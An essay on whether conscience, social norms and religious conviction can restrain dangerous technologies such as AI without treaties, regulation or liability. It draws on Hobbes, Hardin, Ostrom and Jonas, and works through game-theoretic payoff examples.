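# Whether moral and religious commitments can constrain powerful technology without treaties or liability rules

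## What would it mean for values alone to restrain a technology?

Some people who want limits on a dangerous technology rely on conscience, professional ethics or religious conviction to maintain them. Others argue that competition will weaken these commitments unless a treaty, regulation or liability rule backs them.

Artificial intelligence has revived an old argument over whether values alone can restrain a technology. In May 2026 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican's launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* and asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". In December Philippe Fauchet (2026) argued in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that a company setting itself a stricter standard than its rivals falls behind them, so only a global agreement will hold. The two partly agree. According to IBTimes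 UK's *Pope Leo XIV Tells Tech Giants to 'Disarm' AI*, Olah also said that no amount of good intention can override the ambition, financial pressure and competition acting on AI companies, and Fauchet allows that the industry's intentions may be sincere. They still differ over how much sincere intentions can achieve when others are willing to cut corners.

### Commitments, norms and structural remedies

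A moral commitment is a resolve to act or refrain because it is right, and it holds even when breaking it would be advantageous. A chemist who turns down a lucrative job making nerve agents because making them is wrong has a moral commitment, but one who turns it down because the laboratory is too far from home does not. A religious commitment is a moral commitment that rests on a faith's teaching, authority or communal discipline, such as a farmer's refusal to use a tractor because the church forbids them. Both definitions require the commitment to hold even when breaking it would be advantageous, because otherwise every prudent decision not to build something would count as a principled one.

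A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold through approval and disapproval rather than law. Scientists, for example, expect one another not to publish a colleague's results as their own. People who break a norm face informal sanctions, which are penalties without legal force. Colleagues may stop answering their letters, or a supplier may stop selling to them. Such sanctions can be "swift and cutting" (O'Donnell, *Social Norms & Law*, 2007). A legislature can amend a statute, but nobody has a simple way to change a norm on purpose, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) takes from the philosopher Ryan Muldoon.

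Competitive pressure is the loss an actor expects if it holds back while rivals go ahead. A drug company that spends an extra year on safety tests may expect a competitor to take the market in the meantime. (Game theorists often model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does.)

Structural remedies change what actors gain or lose, whatever their values. The three that matter here are treaties, regulation and liability. A treaty is a binding agreement between states, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans its members from developing or stockpiling germ weapons. Regulation is a rule that a public authority makes and enforces, such as Italy's ban on nuclear power. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, as when a manufacturer compensates people its product injured. All three give even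 an executive with no scruples a reason to comply, though that reason can be weak in practice. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so it depends largely on its members keeping their word.

### Three things that people call "values alone"

People who say that values alone restrained a technology, or that they never could, may be talking about private conscience, a community norm backed by informal sanctions, or a public promise that no court can enforce. These work and fail in different ways, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

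Private conscience can restrain people even when nobody is watching. The sociologist Talcott Parsons based a general theory of social order on it, in which people absorb their society's norms so thoroughly that guilt and shame keep them in line without outside penalties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the evidence for this as mixed at best. People's conduct often does not match their stated views. In a 1969 study of discrimination, Warner and DeFleur found that behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society expected of them, and less on what they personally thought right. The study was of racial attitudes, not engineers, so it is limited evidence here. But even if conscience worked perfectly, a refusal would bind only the person who refuses, and a scientist could keep a resolution for forty years while a colleague built the technology.

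A company that breaks a public promise risks its reputation, while a person who breaks a private resolution does not. But that risk is only as large as the chance that someone notices. The standard example is the set of voluntary safety commitments that several AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies carried out these commitments, and that two years later the public record still left it highly uncertain what they had done. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the companies define what safety means, judge their own performance against that definition, and can revise the commitments unilaterally. If outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promise, they have little more to rely on than the company's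 conscience.

Community norms are the hard case. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. This distinguishes a norm from the chemist's resolve, which doesn't depend on other people. Unlike conscience, a norm also provides assurance, a good reason to believe that others will hold back if you do.

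Norms come with penalties, which makes it difficult to say when values alone are restraining a technology. Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists four sources of pain and pleasure, which he calls sanctions, that can make a rule binding: the physical, the political, the moral or popular, and the religious. His example is a man who loses his goods in a fire. If the man forgot to put out his candle, the loss is a punishment of the physical sanction. If a magistrate ordered the burning, it is a punishment of the political sanction, the kind people ordinarily mean by the word. If his neighbours disliked his character and would not help him put the fire out, it is a punishment of the moral sanction, and if God sent the fire because of some sin, of the religious. Bentham held that these pains differ only in the circumstances that produce them,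 not in kind.

Shunning is a penalty but not a law, so both sides can claim it without getting the facts wrong. If a church expels members for owning a forbidden machine, a sceptic about values can call the threat of expulsion an incentive, no different in principle from a fine, while a believer in values can point out that the church restrains its members without a legislature, a police force or a court.

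There is still a decent reason to count shunning as restraint by values. A fine stays in force after the public has lost interest in it, as long as officials keep collecting it. Shunning lasts only while enough members share the conviction behind it and are willing to act on it, usually at some loss to themselves, since whoever shuns a neighbour also loses a customer or a friend. But the commitment may then belong to the community rather than to the individual who complies, because a member who gives up the machine purely from fear of the neighbours has no moral commitment in the sense defined above.

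Informal sanctions also depend on somebody watching. Colin Turnbull, an anthropologist who studied the Ik people of Uganda during a famine, reported that starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. They still recognised the norm of sharing but avoided being seen where it applied. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied why people leave valuable technologies alone, likewise expects governments and corporations to do things widely viewed as unethical when they think they can do them in secret. It gives Soviet research on biological weapons as its best example.

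### Which cases count

History offers plenty of technologies that somebody might have built or used and didn't. For one of them to show that moral or religious commitment can do the restraining by itself, it should pass four tests:

1. The actor could have built or used the technology.
2. The actor stood to gain from it.
3. The actor held back for moral or religious reasons.
4. The actor faced no legal penalty for going ahead.

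AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a looser standard. It defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a situation in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of "concerns about downsides that wouldn't directly affect that actor". The definition does not require the absence of legal pressure. Nor must the actor share the concerns, because the project also covers risks that the decision-maker does not believe in. A company that thinks a danger is imaginary, and stops only because a regulator takes it seriously, would qualify. This standard is sensible for studying whether technologies can be resisted at all, but too broad for testing whether values alone can restrain them.

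AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated, and they show how much difference the stricter tests make. Nuclear power fails them because Italy banned it by law and, in the United States, safety regulation made plants about ten times as expensive to build. The objection to human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, is plainly ethical. But institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, enforce that objection, and AI Impacts traces those boards to an American statute of 1974.

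The last case is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* credits climate scientists and activist groups with blocking even small experiments for years. Of the three cases, this is the closest to restraint by norms alone, but it is hard to say whether anyone could have used the technology. Opponents object to experiments partly on the grounds that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, which is itself a result of the experiments being blocked.

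In all three cases, much of the benefit would have gone to people other than those who had to act, which weakens the cases as evidence of restraint. AI Impacts puts the benefits of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but whoever acts would not collect all of that as profit. Much of the good from replacing coal with nuclear power would have been better public health, spread across millions of people who would never have paid the power company for it. An earlier covid vaccine would have saved many lives without obviously earning Pfizer or Moderna more money, since people would still have wanted the vaccine later. AI Impacts admits that it can't tell whether the temptation was nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance. It still thinks there was some temptation, since it estimates that moving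 from coal to nuclear power could save tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States alone, and some government bodies exist to pursue gains in public health. But an actor that passes up a benefit meant mostly for strangers has not resisted very much, so judging any historical example requires asking who would have made the money or won the war.

It is hard to establish why organisations abandon a technology, and the answer depends a lot on which cases one examines. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examined 91 publicly documented cases in which organisations had abandoned an AI system, and found that ethical concerns contributed to 81 of them. It also surveyed practitioners about systems that their organisations had dropped or, in the practitioners' view, should have dropped. Ethical concerns figured in three of those 17 cases and technical problems in 14.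 Neither set of cases gives a fair estimate of how often ethical concerns stop a project, because the public cases came from a repository of incidents and controversies, where ethical complaints are bound to be common, and only 28 practitioners contributed to the survey. Together, however, they suggest that the well-known cases make ethical concerns look more influential than they are in ordinary decisions.

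Legal or regulatory worries also contributed to at least 37 of the 91 public cases, so by subtraction, at least 27 involved both ethics and law. Those cases can't show what effect ethics would have had alone.

People's stated reasons also may not be their real ones. A firm may present a budget cut as a matter of principle, while other people hide good motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that those who give blood or return a lost wallet often play down their altruism and give a selfish reason instead. When Stanford withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted for spreading misinformation, a spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of maintaining it, according to Chappidi and Singh. We don't know whether the misinformation also influenced the decision.

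For these reasons, long lists of abandoned technologies are weaker evidence than they seem. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and later abandonment, and says that many need much further analysis. The list is good evidence that a technology does not always arrive just because somebody wants it, but probably far fewer than 160 of the cases would pass all four tests.

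### Slowing, narrowing and stopping

Even in a case that passes, values may have restrained the technology only in part. Slowing a technology means it arrives later, narrowing it means confining it to fewer uses, places or people, and stopping it means nobody builds or uses it. People on both sides of the argument tend to call all of these "restraint", so the same event can be counted as a success or a failure.

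Fauchet points out that many nations have nuclear weapons but none has used one in war since 1945. Their use has been narrowed with remarkable success, whatever the cause, but the technology was not stopped, since thousands of the weapons exist. With nuclear power, Italy stopped building plants while France continued. Restrictions in some countries may also have slowed the technology in others. Reactors had been getting cheaper as engineers built more of them, and AI Impacts argues that when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants from about 1970, they also slowed progress in learning to build them cheaply and safely.

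People can easily mistake a pause in work on a technology for a permanent end to it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Chappidi and Singh think abandoned AI systems are likely to be revived. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued operating them in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video surveillance programme and some years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue narrowed its software for screening job applicants by removing the facial analysis, but it kept the product.

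How much restraint is enough depends on how the harm grows. For most technologies so far, it has grown with the quantity in use. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so a norm that keeps most countries from building plants removes most of the danger, even if a few countries ignore it. AI Impacts raises the possibility that AI will be different, and that a single powerful system could endanger everyone. If so, norms and regulations that worked as well as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate, because one builder who ignored them could cause the whole harm.

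## Why might competition defeat a sincere commitment?

In their best-known arguments, sceptics about values accept that many people would sincerely like to hold back, but try to show that these people will go ahead anyway or lose out to others who do.

### Hobbes on promises that nobody enforces

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), where he famously wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He argues that when two people living without a government each promise to do something later, any reasonable suspicion makes the promise void. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so "does but betray himself to his enemy".

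Fear matters as much as greed in this argument. Hobbes lists three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. He says that because some men enjoy conquest, others who would gladly live within modest bounds must increase their power too, or they won't survive for long. Similarly, a laboratory director who doesn't want to build a dangerous machine may build it because she can't rule out that a rival will build it first.

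Hobbes thinks that what he calls the laws of nature, such as keeping one's word, always oblige people to want everyone to follow them. But he thinks people aren't always obliged to act on them, because someone who keeps every promise where nobody else does becomes prey to others. This directly challenges moral commitment, since it implies that anyone who resolves to refrain whatever others do is mistaken about what morality is for. A pacifist would reject that view but could still agree that few people will keep such a resolve.

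Hobbes gives religion a larger role than his line about the sword suggests. He thinks only two things can strengthen a promise: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in not needing to break it. He considers such pride too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth or command. People commonly fear other people more than they fear God, although God has the greater power. But where no government exists, only the fear of God remains, so the most two men can do is have each other swear by the God each of them fears. Religious commitment therefore has a role where no one can enforce promises, which is roughly the position of states towards one another. But an oath works only if the person swearing believes in the God he swears by.

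### Hardin on what happens to the conscientious

Hobbes explains why a sincere person might abandon a commitment. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the American ecologist Garrett Hardin added a reason why people who hold to theirs may not affect the outcome. He pictured a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, while the whole village shares the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman goes on adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

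Hardin thought that appealing to conscience would make this worse over time. His example was population growth. If a society asks couples to have fewer children, the more conscientious couples comply and the others don't, so the people who ignored the appeal raise a larger share of the next generation. If children take after their parents, whether through genes or upbringing, each appeal leaves fewer people who would respond to the next. He thought the same was true of any appeal to conscience to stop people exploiting a commons.

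This claim is speculative when applied to human populations, and the process would take generations. Markets can produce a similar result in a few years without heredity. A firm that gives up a profitable product has less money for hiring and investment, its best engineers may leave for a rival, and soon people who never objected make most of the industry's decisions. The strength of this effect depends on how much restraint costs the firm. A firm could even grow if its customers will pay extra for its scruples.

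Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". He wrote that a bank robber treats the bank as a commons, and that nobody expects to stop bank robbers merely by appealing to their sense of responsibility. Most of the coercion he had in mind was milder than prison, such as parking meters and fines, which keep shoppers from occupying a space all day, and compulsory taxes, which people put up with because voluntary ones would favour those without a conscience.

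In a later essay, which a blog reposted in 2012, Hardin gave a version of the story that requires no inheritance of any kind. A single "nonangel" gains an advantage over the angels, and some of the angels, seeing that they are losing out, start grabbing their share as well. This is probably closer to how industries behave. But the angels who joined in had been willing to hold back only while others did, so they were restrained by a norm rather than a moral commitment in the strict sense.

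### Niebuhr on groups

Hobbes and Hardin mostly write about individuals, whereas companies and governments build most powerful technologies. The Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) that groups behave worse than the people in them. An individual can sympathise with a stranger and sometimes put the stranger's interests first, but Niebuhr thought groups were much less able to check their impulses by reason or to understand what outsiders need. Even the members' virtues can make things worse, as when a government fights a selfish war with soldiers who unselfishly risk their lives for their country.

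People who act for a group also have a more respectable reason to be hard-headed, since they would be sacrificing other people's interests. A chief executive can give up her own bonus as a matter of conscience, but if she gives up a whole market, she also gives up her employees' jobs and her investors' savings, and she may sincerely believe she has no right to do that. She then has moral reasons both to leave the market and to stay in it.

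Niebuhr concluded that relations between groups would always be mainly political, settled by how much power each side has, and that justice between them would require some coercion. His evidence was historical example and his own observation of class, racial and national conflict, so it doesn't show how much worse groups behave than individuals, or whether all kinds of group do. A company can also do things that an individual can't, such as write a principle into its charter so that it outlasts the founder. Even so, more sincerity doesn't solve the trustee's problem.

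### A worked example

A simple game can illustrate what a conscience can and can't change. Suppose two companies can each build a lucrative but dangerous technology or refrain. If both refrain, each gets 3, counting money, safety and anything else it cares about. If both build, each gets 1. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | Company 3, rival 3 | Company 0, rival 4 |
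| Company builds | Company 4, rival 0 | Company 1, rival 1 |

Two companies deciding whether to build a powerful technology can face a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if its rival holds back, a company gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If its rival builds, it gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Both companies therefore build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

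Now suppose both companies have a conscience. Each would feel guilty about exploiting a rival that had held back, which lowers its payoff by 2, but would feel no guilt about building if the rival builds too. Building alone is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. The game has two stable outcomes, which neither company can improve on by switching alone: both restrain, or both build. Game theorists call this an assurance game. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) ranks the four outcomes in the same order and warns that coordinating in such games is difficult outside textbooks.

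Suppose a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is worth 3 to the company if the rival does the same and 0 if the rival builds, for an average of 3*q*. Building is worth 2 if the rival holds back, after subtracting 2 for guilt, and 1 if the rival builds, for an average of 1 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better only if *q* is above one half. Even a company with a genuine conscience will build if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely to build than not, and the rival is making the same guess about the company. Stronger guilt helps, since subtracting 4 instead of 2 would lower the threshold to one quarter. But no finite amount of guilt would lower it to zero, because the company feels this guilt only if its rival holds back.

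The economist Amartya Sen distinguished the prisoner's dilemma from the assurance game in a 1967 paper on how much a society should save for future generations. People in a prisoner's dilemma need something that compels them to cooperate, whereas people in an assurance game need only confidence that others will cooperate too.

The philosopher John Rawls used Sen's distinction to explain why even citizens who share a sense of justice would want public enforcement. They may suspect that some of their neighbours are not paying their taxes, and the suspicion tempts them to stop paying too. Penalties remove the grounds for suspicion, and in a well-ordered society officials might never need to impose them. If Rawls is right, someone who asks for a law isn't admitting that her own values are weak. Rawls also thought that values could sometimes be enough. *Rawlsian Stability and the Hazards of Envy*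 (Manolatos, 2018) explains his argument that the dilemma goes away if citizens judge that they are better off being just and all know this about one another. But he was describing an ideally just society, and rival companies and states don't operate in one.

A religious prohibition often differs from the guilt in the example, because a church that forbids a machine usually forbids it whether or not outsiders have one. Suppose building lowers a believing company's payoff by 2 whatever its rival does. Building is then worth 2 if the rival restrains and −1 if the rival builds, while restraint is worth 3 and 0 respectively. Restraint is better in both cases, so the believer no longer has to guess what its rival will do. If both companies hold the belief, both restrain and neither needs to trust the other.

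If the rival doesn't hold the belief, however, it builds and gets 4, while the believer gets 0. The technology then exists even though the believer kept its commitment. A fine of 2 on anyone who builds would have changed the rival's choice as well. For a sceptic, that is the main attraction of structural remedies, at least where someone can enforce them.

These results depend on the prize for building alone being modest. If it rises from 4 to 10, a company with the first kind of conscience gets 10 − 2 = 8 by exploiting its rival and 3 by holding back, so both companies build again. Mutual restraint would now be stable only if the moral cost were more than 7. A religious company whose belief is worth only 2 to it would also build whenever it expected its rival to hold back. Hobbes made the same point about punishment, which he said must be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking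 their word. Weak laws have the same problem, since a fine of 2 wouldn't secure restraint with a prize of 10 either. Only people who would refuse to build however large the prize are unaffected, and the game doesn't show how many of them there are or how likely they are to run companies.

The numbers also hold only if each company cares solely about how well it does itself. Hobbes, who counted glory among the causes of quarrel, thought that people care a great deal about how they compare with others. If each company also values every point of lead over its rival at half a point, then with the prize of 4 and the guilt of 2, building alone is worth 4 − 2 + 2 = 4. This is more than 3, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. Manolatos argues that Rawls saw envy as a threat to a just society separate from the problem of assurance. Envy seems to be a separate threat in races between companies or states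 too, where being ahead is often much of the aim.

### When one defector is enough

If only two companies can build a technology, each has to trust just one rival to hold back. Many technologies have more potential builders, and sometimes one of them is enough to introduce the technology. If each of *n* able actors independently goes ahead with probability *p*, the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With twenty actors who each have a 95% chance of holding back, that probability is only about 36%. To raise it to 90%, each actor would need about a 99.5% chance of holding back.

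The risk that someone defects also grows over time. If five actors each independently have a 1% chance of defecting in any given year, the chance that all five hold out for twenty years is only about 37%.

Someone who breaks a shared commitment may mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model a group of people who all want only the common good and can each take some step alone, such as releasing a dangerous discovery. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for everybody, and is more likely to be badly wrong in a larger group. In their example, the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and people's estimates are typically off by about 1. One person acting alone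 would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, but in a group of four, the chance that at least one person does so is about half.

More conscience may not be enough to solve this problem, because everyone in the model is already conscientious. The problem also occurs in practice. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and all four kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. They had considered the risk of helping other countries get the bomb and decided that the benefits of openness justified it.

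Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy that is itself a norm. People who find that they could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, for instance by sharing their reasoning, demanding a higher expected benefit before they act, or going along with what a majority of those able to act would choose. Someone can follow this norm while still thinking the majority is wrong. It requires conscientious people to act on their own judgement less often, which is an odd demand to make of them but may be necessary. The norm can't do much to restrain an actor that wants the profit, or one that votes but intends to ignore the result.

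A general rule against acting alone faces a serious objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't, and many people are glad he did. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on a web forum, defends unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm over history, perhaps because people used to defer too much to authority. The objection is weaker for something like an engineered virus, where a single mistake could outweigh many successes.

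The arithmetic instead favors restraint when a technology needs many contributors, because a single conscientious refusal can stop it. If a project needs all of twenty specialist suppliers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the project has only a 36% chance of going ahead. Conscience should therefore be better at restraining projects that need many willing people than projects that a small team can do alone. But few contributors are irreplaceable, and a supplier that refuses may only lose the order to someone else.

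### Few actors, reputations and governed commons

Assuming that twenty actors decide independently is pessimistic for many technologies. Often only a handful of organisations have the money and expertise to develop them, and three actors who are each 95% reliable have about an 86% chance of all holding back. They can also talk to one another, and a shared norm makes them more likely to make the same choice. If twenty such actors always made the same choice, the chance that they would all hold back would be 95%, compared with 36% if they decided independently.

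Promises of restraint are less informative than they seem in the assurance game, even though both sides prefer mutual restraint. A company that intends to build still gets a payoff of 2 if its rival restrains and only 1 if its rival builds, so it also has a reason to promise restraint. In laboratory games, however, people keep promises more often than this reasoning suggests.

Reputation can support restraint even between companies with no conscience. Suppose they play the original game repeatedly, and each permanently stops holding back once the other has built. A company that builds first gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, instead of the 3 per round it would have earned through restraint. Holding back is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one third. If building first earns 10 instead of 4, that chance must be at least seven ninths (about 78%).

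Hobbes offers a version of this argument in his reply to a "fool" who says that breaking a promise is reasonable whenever it pays. Hobbes answers that nobody survives without allies, and that a man who openly breaks his word can keep his allies only through their mistakes, which he cannot reasonably count on. But the fool has in mind a betrayal so profitable that the traitor no longer has to care about other people's disapproval or even their power. Hobbes replies that nobody can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and that if it does, it teaches others to try the same thing. This may be right about rebellions, but it is less convincing about a technology that could give its first owner a lasting advantage over everybody else, because the others might never get a chance to retaliate or do the same.

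The best evidence against Hardin comes from real commons. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom gathered field studies of pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, and found that some communities had looked after theirs for centuries without state control or division into private property. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the mountain pasture than he could feed through the winter. Törbel's herdsmen could talk, make rules and recognise one another, which the herdsmen in Hardin's argument can't do. In a later essay, Hardin limited his claim of ruin to the "unmanaged" commons.

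Ostrom's villagers enforced their rules with monitoring and penalties rather than relying on conscience. In Törbel, an official fined people who sent too many cows to graze, and he kept half of the money. In some Japanese villages, guards patrolled the common land and could demand cash and saké from anyone caught breaking the rules. The lasting systems generally had monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated or serious offences. Ostrom thought that people kept the rules largely because they could see others keeping them, which makes the villages look more like the assurance game than the prisoner's dilemma. She also described fisheries and groundwater basins where users had failed to organise, so her evidence shows that communities can govern themselves under favourable conditions, but not that they usually will.

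Those conditions are hard to reproduce for many powerful technologies. Neighbours can count cows on a mountainside much more easily than a company can see what a competitor is doing in its laboratory. Small first penalties also make sense only if the first offence does little damage. One cow too many doesn't destroy a meadow, so the village can fine its owner lightly and see whether he behaves next summer. If the first offence were the release of a deadly virus, the penalty would come too late to prevent the harm.

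## Why do some think rules cannot work without moral conviction?

The official who fined Törbel's herdsmen kept half the money, so he had a reason to enforce the rule even if he cared nothing for the meadow. But somebody first had to want the rule, and most of the herdsmen had to be willing to live under it. Several writers on technology think that all laws depend on people in this way, and that a society without the right convictions either won't pass the laws it needs or won't keep them. Their shared argument goes roughly like this:

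1. A law restrains a technology only if people write it, most people obey it without a policeman beside them, somebody reports those who break it, and officials act on the reports.
2. Doing these things often costs people more than the law can repay them.
3. People will therefore do them reliably only if they have some further motive, which the law itself can't supply.
4. If the law protects those who can't reward or punish anyone, such as future generations, that motive has to be largely moral or religious.

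### Beliefs about nature

The historian Lynn White (1967), in *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis*, gave a religious version of the argument. He thought that how people treat their surroundings depends on what they believe about their place in the world. In antiquity, he wrote, people believed that every tree, spring and hill had a guardian spirit, which they placated before felling a tree or damming a stream. Christianity rejected these spirits and taught that God had made everything in nature for human use. White thought that even people who considered themselves post-Christian still treated nature as theirs to exploit.

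Science and technology had grown out of the same attitude, so White doubted that more of either would prevent an ecological disaster. He also thought specific measures, such as banning the bomb, were too partial. He believed people needed to find a new religion or rethink their old one. He proposed Saint Francis of Assisi, who called the ant his brother and fire his sister, as a patron saint for ecologists.

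White's own examples weaken his argument. He mentions that the Romans cut down forests to build warships and that prehistoric hunters may have helped exterminate the mammoths and other giant mammals, so belief in guardian spirits can't have protected nature very well. He also infers that medieval scientists had religious motives from how consistently they said so, but they would have said the same if religious reasons were merely the respectable ones to give. Even if a religion did create the problem, something else might solve it.

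The United States passed a far-reaching Clean Air Act in 1970, and its air became much cleaner without large numbers of people adopting the views of Saint Francis. A defender of White could answer that the law followed a change in what people cared about, since about 20 million Americans had taken part in the first Earth Day that April. This is a fair reply, but it suggests only that laws need moral convictions, not that the convictions must be religious.

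### Duties to people who cannot vote

Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher, thought that technology had outgrown every earlier system of ethics, secular or religious. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) observed that older moral rules concern people alive at the same time, such as neighbours, friends and enemies. That was reasonable when nobody could do lasting damage to nature or to distant generations. The effects of modern technology spread across the world, accumulate and can't be undone, so Jonas proposed a new imperative: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

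He didn't think the duty to keep humanity going followed from Immanuel Kant's test, which asks whether you could will, without contradicting yourself, that everyone act as you do. You can want humanity to enjoy itself now and die out later without contradiction, so the duty needs some other foundation.

Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy rather than private conduct, so he wasn't proposing that conscience replace law. He worried that elected governments answer only to present interests. "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless," he wrote.

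Jonas also asked whether any ethics could control such powers without a sense of the sacred. Fear may restrain people from dangers that could hit them personally, but he thought it was too weak against distant harms, especially when the first steps look innocent. People in awe of the sacred would refuse a forbidden act whatever the odds and however large the prize. The payoffs in the game between two companies couldn't guarantee that refusal.

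But Jonas thought that religion no longer had this hold on people and could not be revived to help ethics. He concluded that ethics must be based on reason, and his later book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, bases duties to posterity on a secular metaphysics. Even if that metaphysics is right, it explains only why people should protect the future, and they may accept the whole argument and still not act on it. Jonas recognised in 1972 that a convincing theory and a political force to represent the future were separate needs. He put the theory first, which leaves the harder practical question open.

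The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012) argue in *Moral Enhancement*, an article drawn from their book *Unfit for the Future*, that voters neglect the future because human morality evolved in groups of no more than about 150 people. We care most about family and friends, discount the distant future, and feel less responsible for harm when many others contribute to it. These habits worked tolerably well when people had simple tools, but they don't prepare us for climate change or nuclear war. Strict climate laws would be unpopular, so politicians who want a second term won't propose them. Savulescu and Persson's unusual remedy is to enhance people's morality.

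A common defence of democracy is the jury theorem, which holds that a large group usually chooses correctly if each member is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Among 10,001 voters who each independently have a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Savulescu and Persson point out that the theorem works just as well in reverse. If bias lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. (Real voters influence one another, so neither figure should be taken literally.)

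They therefore want research into moral bioenhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes or devices that would make people more altruistic, to supplement moral education. They admit that the research has barely begun and may never succeed, and that the people who develop and choose the treatments would need them too. Andersson (2014), in *Moral enhancement won't work*, thinks the selfishness that makes the proposal desirable to its supporters would also make it fail. Selfish people have little reason to take a pill that would make them less selfish, and if voters won't accept a carbon tax for the sake of future generations, they seem unlikely to accept compulsory medication.

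### People who keep and report on the rules

A law depends on people complying with it and reporting those who don't to the authorities. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made this point in Wired (2000) when he argued for giving up the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared that these fields would produce things that could copy themselves. He also feared that small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, which anyone can copy, without needing a material like the uranium in a nuclear bomb.

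Joy considered two alternatives to giving up the work. One was to build defences, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the planet, but he thought it might attack the living things it was meant to protect. The other was to escape into space, which would leave most people behind. That left relinquishment, his term for not developing certain technologies and not seeking certain kinds of knowledge.

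Joy thought conscience had to be backed by a larger system of verification than any before it, because companies that guard their trade secrets were doing the work and forbidden research could look much like legitimate research. Since this made verification difficult, he also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations "even at high personal cost". Inspectors who don't know which laboratory to visit need an employee to tell them, and that employee may lose a career by doing so.

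He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a hopeful precedent. But by his own account, the United States gave them up because they were hard to invent and easy to copy, so developing them would have made the country less safe. That decision was prudent, but it doesn't show that a country would give up a weapon it expected to benefit from.

Joy turned to the Dalai Lama's *Ethics for the New Millennium* for an ethical basis. As Joy describes it, the Dalai Lama argues that people depend on one another and need a stronger sense of universal responsibility, and that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. The Dalai Lama wrote for readers of any faith or none, but interdependence is a central Buddhist teaching, and the argument doesn't require a creator who gives commands. Unlike a prohibition, it makes a technology's rewards less attractive.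 Someone who really believes that more wealth and power won't make her happier has less to give up by leaving a technology alone. But a rival who doesn't believe this still has the full incentive to pursue it, which leads to the same result as the game in the previous section.

### Do good institutions need good people?

James Madison, a main drafter of the American constitution, wanted institutions that would work with people as they are. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788). He proposed dividing power among officials whose ambitions would check one another, so that each would protect the public partly by protecting his own position.

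Some people say that every inspector needs an honest supervisor, every supervisor an honest auditor, and so on, until somebody has to be honest for no reward. A good reply is that officials can watch one another in a circle, and a government can pay them for catching offenders, as Törbel did. But rivalry between officials only helps if they want different things. If the legislature, the president and the courts all think their country must win a technological race, their rivalry gives none of them a reason to stop it.

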